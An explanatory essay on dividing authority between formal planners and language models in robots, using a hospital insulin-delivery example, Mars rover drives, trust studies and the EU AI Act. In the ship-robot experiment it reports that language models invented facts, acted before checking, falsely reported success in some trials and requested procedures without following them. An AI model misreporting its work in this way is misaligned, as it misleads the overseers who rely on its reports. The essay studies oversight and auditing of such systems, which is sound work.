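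The user has to watch for proposed changes that make a request feasible by altering what they wanted. One infeasible request specified a depth of 2 mm, while the drilling module could only produce depths from 5 to 10 mm, and a destination station that the conveyor did not serve. The system proposed changing the depth to 5 mm, which would change the product. In two of the five runs, it also proposed changing the destination to the station where the part already was. The solver accepted that change and dropped the transport step, although the user wanted the part moved.

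The five successful repairs do not show that people catch such proposals. A repair counted as successful if the system applied the change and the solver then found a plan, so a plan without the transport step would pass. Vieira da Silva and colleagues call for a larger evaluation with real users who are not experts.

### Two drives on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has used Anthropic's language model Claude to plan routes for its Perseverance rover on Mars, where mistakes are very expensive. The rover drove 210 metres along these routes on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions.

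Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than the model had.

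JPL says the drives were planned "without the input of human route planners", which is too strong. Besides the changes Anthropic describes, NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* notes that the mission's drivers used the rover's own pictures to determine the first stretch of the second drive. None of these accounts names the person who approved the final commands.

The drivers' review was useful because they had evidence that the model lacked. A nurse in the hospital has the same advantage if she can see the corridor, but much less if she sees only the robot's description of it. The mission also had time for a review before each drive. Two successful drives are far too few to show how often reviewers would catch a dangerous route, and the report that the drivers had to change little comes from the company that made the model.

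### Approval by habit

Adding a person does not automatically improve decisions. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis of 370 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and when the AI alone was better than the person alone.

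*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge plans from a formal planner and from a language model. Thirty people recruited online each saw eight plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Two plans came from Fast Downward, the formal planner, and six from three versions of a GPT-4o planner. By design, all the formal planner's plans were correct, as were half of the language model's. Participants accepted or rejected each plan, earned a bonus for judging correctly, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after learning more about the plan.

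| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal planner | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Language model, with refinement | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

In the refinement version, participants chose a step from which the language model should rewrite its plan. Trust was higher and accuracy lower than with the plain version, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants may have assumed the revised plan was correct and examined it less closely. If so, letting a nurse adjust a plan could make her more likely to approve a bad one.

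A third version of the language-model planner came with explanations, and participants' accuracy rose to 1.76 out of 2. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because participants read them before deciding and the explanations stated whether the plan was correct. Participants still gave the wrong answer about 12% of the time. Their accuracy is also hard to compare between the formal planner and the language model, because someone who accepted every plan would score 2 out of 2 on the formal planner's plans and 1 out of 2 on the language model's.

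Participants misjudged 24% of the plain language model's plans. If a nurse misjudged disputed deliveries at the same rate, asking her would have an expected loss of about 7.2 in the routine example, compared with 4.13 for refusing. Her error rate may well be lower, because nurses know their ward better than the participants knew the puzzles. Participants also judged one planner at a time, so the study doesn't show which one people believe when a planner and a language model disagree.

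If 98% of plans are good, a nurse who approves everything is right 98% of the time, so habitual approval is hard to notice without a test. A hospital can test for it by occasionally asking the nurse about a plan it knows to be bad, with the robot set not to carry it out. A nurse who catches only half of bad plans has about a 3% chance of catching five in a row.

### What to put in the question

In many systems, the language model also writes the explanation that the person reads. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) uses one to explain a formal planner's routes to people who do not know how the planner works. This is helpful when the two agree, but when they disagree, the person would learn the planner's reasons only from the language model.

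A program can avoid this by copying the failed precondition directly from the validator into a prewritten sentence. The nurse should also see the language model's objection, the exact assumption in dispute and what the robot will do after each answer.

| | Dispute A | Dispute B |
|---|---|---|
| Formal core | No plan, because "corridor clear" is missing | The plan is valid and ends at the trolley |
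| Language model | Drive round the paper cup | The insulin may spoil beside the radiator |
| Assumption in dispute | Anything on the floor blocks the robot | Any surface on the ward will do |
| Question | Can the robot get past safely on this trip? | Must this dose stay cold until someone uses it? |
| If yes | The robot drives past this cup | The robot uses the refrigerator shelf |
| If no | A porter takes the insulin | The robot uses the trolley |

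A nurse has to think about the corridor or the dose to answer these questions sensibly, whereas she could press an "approve" button out of habit. A camera image would help in dispute A, since the written description may leave out a puddle.

The answer must apply only to the question asked. If the nurse agrees that the robot can drive past this cup, the system should not take her answer as permission to delete "clear" from the rule for driving. Whether to change the rule is a separate question for someone responsible for the domain model.

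### While the robot waits

Waiting can do harm too. If the robot has already collected the insulin when it reaches the cup, the dose gets warmer in the corridor while the nurse is busy. The robot may also be blocking a bed. It is better to check for disagreements before the robot leaves the pharmacy, where the insulin can stay cold until an answer arrives.

The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the robot goes ahead after ten minutes, the component that accepted the plan has final authority. If it gives up, the component that rejected the plan does. Returning the insulin to the pharmacy is a reasonable default for a routine delivery, but for an urgent one the system should contact a second person well before the deadline.

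A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the Perseverance rover cannot wait for a person's decision about every rock. Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, reports that it now covers almost all its routes without direct human intervention. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe additional software that makes scheduling decisions on board. People set some limits in advance. According to NASA, the self-driving software on the December drive could choose routes only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map.

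A hospital could similarly approve certain corridors where the robot may pass small litter at walking pace, and have it ask everywhere else. When an answer arrives, the system should take a new camera image and run the validator again before the robot moves, because someone may have stepped into the corridor since the nurse looked.

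## Auditability against robustness

Auditability is an outsider's ability to establish why a system acted and to reproduce the decision. If the robot passes every check, drives round the cup and still knocks somebody over, an investigator will want to know why it moved, which component allowed it, and whether the same inputs would produce the same decision. Robustness is acceptable behaviour in conditions that nobody foresaw when writing the specification, such as litter in a corridor or a radiator beside a trolley.

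People who want the formal core to have final authority tend to value auditability most, while those who want to give the language model more latitude tend to value robustness most. Better measurements alone won't settle this disagreement, because a hospital could reasonably prefer a robot whose decisions it can explain to one that delivers slightly more insulin. A system can also have one property without the other. In dispute B, for example, the insulin would spoil even if the records showed exactly why the robot chose the trolley.

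### Six language models on a ship

Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, argue for formal authority from an experiment with HARMONIC, their robot control system. Its upper layer, OntoAgent, is a cognitive architecture, which here means a program that reasons from written knowledge about concepts, causes and procedures. Like a PDDL planner, OntoAgent checks each step's preconditions against an explicit description of the situation. If it lacks a fact it needs, it looks for a way to get it, such as asking a colleague. An auditor can trace every command back to entries in its knowledge base.

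The researchers replaced OntoAgent with six language models in turn and left the rest of the robot unchanged. In the test scenario, a mechanic reports that a ship's engine is overheating. The robot helps find the cause, then fetches a new thermostat. Before it sets off, it has to know where the ship keeps the part and what the part looks like, and ask the mechanic about the part's features. It also has to choose between two commands for driving to the storeroom. "Search" stops the robot automatically when it detects the part, while "waypoint" follows a stored path and relies on the upper layer to send a stop command in time.

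The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each attempted the task five times with only its own knowledge and five times with an English version of OntoAgent's procedures, for a total of 30 trials per condition.

| Measure | OntoAgent | Own knowledge | With procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the thermostat's features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
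| Invented features of the thermostat | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes from engine knowledge before using the service log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Chose "search" | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

In all 15 trials where a model chose "waypoint", it failed and did not recover. In about four of them, the model reported success without finding the thermostat. Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the deficits are architectural, because many persisted even after the models had access to the right procedures. They argue that cognitive architectures should keep primary authority over reasoning, while language models handle language.

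The comparison favours OntoAgent because its developers used its own behaviour as the reference for correct behaviour. A language model lost credit for consulting the service log before suggesting a cause, although a competent mechanic might well start there. With the procedures available, the models acted prematurely in 18 trials and completed the task in 25, so in at least 13 trials they completed the task despite acting prematurely. Acting prematurely could be far more serious in a pharmacy, where the robot might collect the wrong strength of insulin.

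Oruganti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one scenario with only five trials per model in each condition. The trials also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because repeated runs of one model with reduced randomness are likely to be similar. The reduction in premature action came mainly from three of the six models.

The experiment lacks two comparisons that matter more for the question of authority. OntoAgent's own knowledge was never missing anything the task required, so the experiment doesn't measure its robustness. The researchers also didn't test a language model with a formal precondition check, which could have refused the "search" command until the thermostat's features and location were on record. Byrd and colleagues found that such a check greatly improved GPT-4o's performance on household tasks. Oruganti and colleagues object that adding such devices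 slowly rebuilds what a cognitive architecture already provides. They may be right that the purpose-built system is simpler, but their experiment doesn't compare it with a hybrid.

### Letting the process determine the next step

A more limited form of formal authority lets the language model make judgments but not control what happens next. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes this for industries such as drug manufacturing. When a factory finds a contaminated raw material, for example, staff must classify the problem, contain it, find the cause, approve corrective measures and keep a tamper-proof record. The company already maintains a formal model of this process, and Rombach and colleagues hold that "the process model, not the LLM, must determine the action space".

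In their example, the process reaches the step that classifies a problem's severity. A program gives the language model a description of the problem, the relevant rules, and figures from past cases, and allows it to answer only "minor", "major" or "critical". The program checks that the answer has the right form and follows the rule that a critical problem must trigger a report to the authorities. If the answer fails, the program sends it back with the violated constraint; otherwise the process moves on. The language model can't skip an approval or start a later step early, whatever it outputs.

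Rombach and colleagues argue against letting the language model choose its steps and relying on a monitor alone to detect violations. In a regulated industry, they say, a violation that has occurred is itself a finding against the company, even if a monitor detected it. Their approach prevents violations of the required order and approvals, but it does not make the judgments correct. A language model can still call a dangerous contamination "minor" in the right format, so they would keep the monitors as well. The most useful condition to check would be something like "this measure addresses the cause", but they say formal methods alone cannot verify that.

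Their paper is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the approach to be practical. The approach also depends on an organisation having an up-to-date formal process model. A hospital pharmacy may have written rules for storing and signing out medicines that an engineer could convert into such a model, but it is much less likely to have a model of everything that might be lying in a corridor.

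### What nobody has written down

The argument for giving a language model latitude begins with those corridors, an open world where new objects and events keep appearing. McCarthy's qualification problem means that no finite list of conditions will cover them all. A formal core can still behave acceptably in an unforeseen situation if stopping is safe. A robot that waits in front of an unfamiliar object does no harm if nobody needs its cargo. But if a patient needs the dose, waiting is harmful, and the formal core cannot work out a better response from facts it does not contain.

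Many goals are also informal. A hospital could instruct its robot's planner never to harm a patient, but nobody knows how to define harm completely in a planning language. An engineer would have to substitute something measurable, such as keeping the robot a metre away from people. That rule would stop the robot from handing insulin to a nurse, yet allow it to block the path of a patient hurrying to the toilet. A language model can apply an instruction such as "be considerate to patients who are unsteady on their feet", though it may do so badly. The hospital could have a second model and a person review the model's decisions, which would catch some mistakes but would not formally guarantee that the instruction is followed.

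The third consideration is modelling effort. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the main conference on automated planning, points out that even a trip to a conference has too many details to model comfortably. Listing every airline, departure time and possible layover would make the domain model very large and could make the planner ineffective. A single language-model agent, however, can book flights, taxis and hotels if the system changes the agent's input text.

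Using a language model can save less work than it appears to. Oruganti and colleagues report that writing the English procedures for their language models took about as much effort and expertise as building the formal knowledge. A language model saves the most work when general knowledge is enough, such as knowing that heat damages insulin. When the task depends on local facts, such as which drawer a ward keeps cool, someone has to write them down for either the language model or the planner.

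### An outline from the planner and details from the model

Some designers divide authority by level of detail. In the demonstration by Daneshi and colleagues, the classical planner Fast Downward produces an outline of a trip, and a booking agent based on the language model Gemma 4 carries out each step. The agent can compare real prices and times that are missing from the PDDL files. It also has access to the traveller's budget, which the planner does not.

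If the planned hotel is too expensive, the agent books a different one. A monitoring program detects the mismatch, another language-model agent writes the new booking into the problem file, and the planner plans the rest of the trip around it. Daneshi and colleagues also suggest that agents could propose additions to the planning model, such as a budget if an agent kept exceeding it. They describe the system as a demonstration and give no success rates. The system does not yet handle cases where no available option fits the budget.

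This arrangement is more robust than a fixed plan, but it makes the final files less informative. The validator could confirm that the revised trip is consistent, but the choice of hotel depended on a budget that is not in the domain model. An auditor with only the final problem file would see the second hotel and no sign that the planner had chosen another. The hospital would have the same difficulty if its robot's language model could pick any surface on the ward and then update the file to match.

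Saraiva and Kirste's *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, another paper from the conference's workshops, puts the formal check between the language model and the file. The model builds a planning problem through calls to Unified Planning, a software library for describing and solving such problems, and never edits the file itself. Each call declares one or more objects, initial facts or goals. The library accepts a declaration only if it fits the domain model and earlier declarations, and otherwise returns an error message.

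The experiments used two open-weight models and 2,550 problems from Blocks World, Logistics and a domain about planetary rovers. When Qwen 3.5 built the problem descriptions through calls to the library, 0.24% differed from the reference, compared with 7.06% when it wrote the PDDL directly. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.59% and 5.53%. The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls, and 43% of those rejections prevented a change that would have made the description inaccurate.

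The method records each declaration the model proposed and each one the library refused, which helps an auditor find where an error entered. But the library can test only whether a declaration is consistent with what it already has, so in dispute A it would accept an invented "corridor clear". About 82% of the remaining inaccurate descriptions contained extra initial facts. The tests also covered only standardised requests in three toy domains, with the domain model supplied.

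### What an audit trail can contain

A hospital that gives its formal core final authority can keep a detailed record of each decision:

| Record | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model version, prompt and exact output | What the model proposed | Why it proposed it |
| Domain model and problem file | Which facts and rules the formal core used | Whether they matched the ward |
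| Plan | Which steps the system chose | Whether an unmodelled alternative was better |
| Validator's verdict | That the plan is executable and reaches the written goal | Whether the hospital wanted that goal |
| Certificate of unsolvability | That no modelled plan reaches the goal | Whether an unmodelled plan would |
| Edits, test results and approvals | Who changed a rule, and what tests it passed | Whether the approver understood the effects |

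The certificate is the least familiar item. Eriksson and colleagues base theirs on a set of states *S* that the system can never leave. With *s*₀ for the initial state and *G* for the facts in the goal, the set must satisfy three conditions:

- *s*₀ is in *S*.
- No state in *S* contains all of *G*.
- If *s* is in *S* and an action *a* is applicable there, then (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*) is also in *S*.

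The system starts inside the set, every action keeps it inside, and the goal lies outside, so no sequence of actions can reach the goal. For dispute A, *S* could be all the states in which the robot is in the pharmacy, the corridor is not clear and the insulin is not on the ward, with the map unchanged. The robot can pick up the insulin or put it down without leaving *S*. It cannot drive, because the only connection leads to the corridor and driving there requires "corridor clear". An independent program can check all three conditions without repeating the planner's search, provided the certificate describes *S* compactly.

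The record should distinguish a proof that no plan exists from a planner timeout. Saraiva and Kirste's system makes a similar distinction, treating a planner's report of "proven unsolvable" as a final answer and sending other failures back to the language model. A certificate would let an auditor check that report without trusting the planner.

No item in this trail shows that the domain model was right. In dispute B, the validator would approve the warm trolley every time the auditor reran it. To detect errors in the domain model, the auditor needs evidence from outside the formal core, such as camera images, a thermometer reading or a pharmacist's account.

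### Why a model's stated reasons are weaker evidence

According to Rombach and colleagues, an auditor has to ask why the system took a step at that point, what evidence the language model used in its judgment, and whether the result met the formal constraints. The auditor can answer the first question from the process model and the last from the validation record. Both are faithful by construction because they record the rules and checks that controlled the process. A language model's explanation, however, is more generated text, which may not describe the computation that produced the decision.

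The ship experiment shows how such text can mislead an investigator. When the models could use the procedures, the share of trials in which their diagnoses expressed uncertainty rose from 43% to 93%, but the average number of unsupported factual claims per trial did not fall (it was 1.4 without the procedures and 1.6 with them). Claude Opus 4.6 requested the fetching procedure in 80% of trials but never followed it, so a log that recorded only the request could make it seem that the robot had done as instructed.

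Reproducing a language model's judgment is also difficult. Oruganti and colleagues note that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, and a provider may have withdrawn the model by the time somebody investigates. The hospital can partly solve this by storing the exact output. Under a hard veto, an auditor can then run the validator on the stored plan and reproduce the approval, even though nobody can reproduce how the model produced the plan. If the language model had final authority, the auditor could not reliably reproduce the final decision.

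Logging the model's proposals, objections and edits is still useful. If the insulin spoils, staff can check the log to see whether the model warned about the radiator and how the system responded. Over many deliveries, the hospital can compare objections with outcomes to estimate the error rates it needs for weighing future objections. A stated reason can also be true whether or not it caused the output. A pharmacist can check the claim that insulin spoils in heat without knowing how the model produced it.

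### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers record-keeping and human oversight in separate articles. Both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and whether a hospital robot falls in that class would depend on its design and intended use.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A language model's edit to a safety precondition could conceivably qualify, so a hospital would be wise to log every edit. The article prescribes minimum log contents only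 for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and does not mention plans, proofs or stated reasons.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation or oversight, which these logs do not capture. For the hospital, this would mean recording the question the nurse saw and her answer, as well as her button press.

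Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with measures proportionate to the risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. The designer has to work out what "safe" means for each task, because a robot that halts in the corridor may be carrying a dose that is getting warmer.

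Neither article gives final authority to a formal planner or a language model. A system with a hard veto and one with more latitude could both comply, if their records and means of oversight are adequate. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve every action in advance.

These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Rombach and colleagues use the earlier date, so their argument that the law makes such designs urgent is now somewhat weaker.

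### Recording and checking every change

A hospital can keep much of both auditability and robustness by letting the language model object and propose edits to the domain model, but not apply them. This design reuses the safeguards against silent drift. The system records each proposal with its evidence and tests it on a copy of the domain model, and the planner searches again only after a responsible person approves the edit.

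Drug manufacturers have a similar rule for people. Rombach and colleagues note that whoever investigates a problem may not approve the corrective measures. In the hospital, the language model likewise could not approve an edit it had proposed.

In dispute B, the language model could flag that the trolley is beside a radiator and propose a term for surfaces that keep medicine cold. A pharmacist could approve the term and specify which surfaces it applies to, and the planner would then choose the refrigerator shelf. Auditability and robustness do not conflict in this case, because the robot would respond sensibly to a danger that the original specification missed and an auditor could reproduce the new decision from the stored files.

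The design is slower than letting the language model act. Adding a new term may take a pharmacist and an engineer an afternoon, and the insulin dose cannot be delayed that long. The delay matters less if the same kinds of surprise recur. Suppose a hospital has 100 surprises a year of only ten kinds, and one approved edit resolves each kind. The hospital would wait for an edit ten times and could handle the other 90 surprises with the planner. If nearly every surprise were of a new kind, it would wait almost every time.

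Checking can also take many steps. In Saraiva and Kirste's experiment, Qwen 3.5 made an average of 24.5 modelling calls per problem, while GPT-OSS made 3.2 and often declared a whole problem at once. Runs with a single large declaration were still accurate 99.5% of the time, so fewer calls need not mean many more errors. But the researchers found from the logs that declarations made one at a time left a clearer record of where each part of the problem came from.

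The design also covers less than a language model that is free to act on anything it notices. The language model may notice that a patient looks frightened of the robot, but the planner can use this only if the domain model has a term for it and the camera program can detect it reliably. Some concerns will never be expressible as such a term. A reviewer with too many proposals may start approving them by habit or rejecting any that take long to understand. Neither the tests nor the reviewer will catch a danger that the language model overlooks and nobody else has thought of.

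Auditability and robustness conflict most when a situation is both new and urgent. If the robot meets an obstacle that the planner has no term for, and a patient needs the dose within minutes, there may be no time to add a term and test it. The hospital can have the robot wait for a person, which keeps the decision auditable but may harm the patient. Or it can let the language model choose and log everything. An auditor could then establish what the model output and who had allowed it to decide, but could not reproduce its judgment. A hospital could permit the second option in advance where the worst likely result is minor, as when the robot turns back and tries another corridor at walking pace, and forbid it wherever the robot might hit someone.
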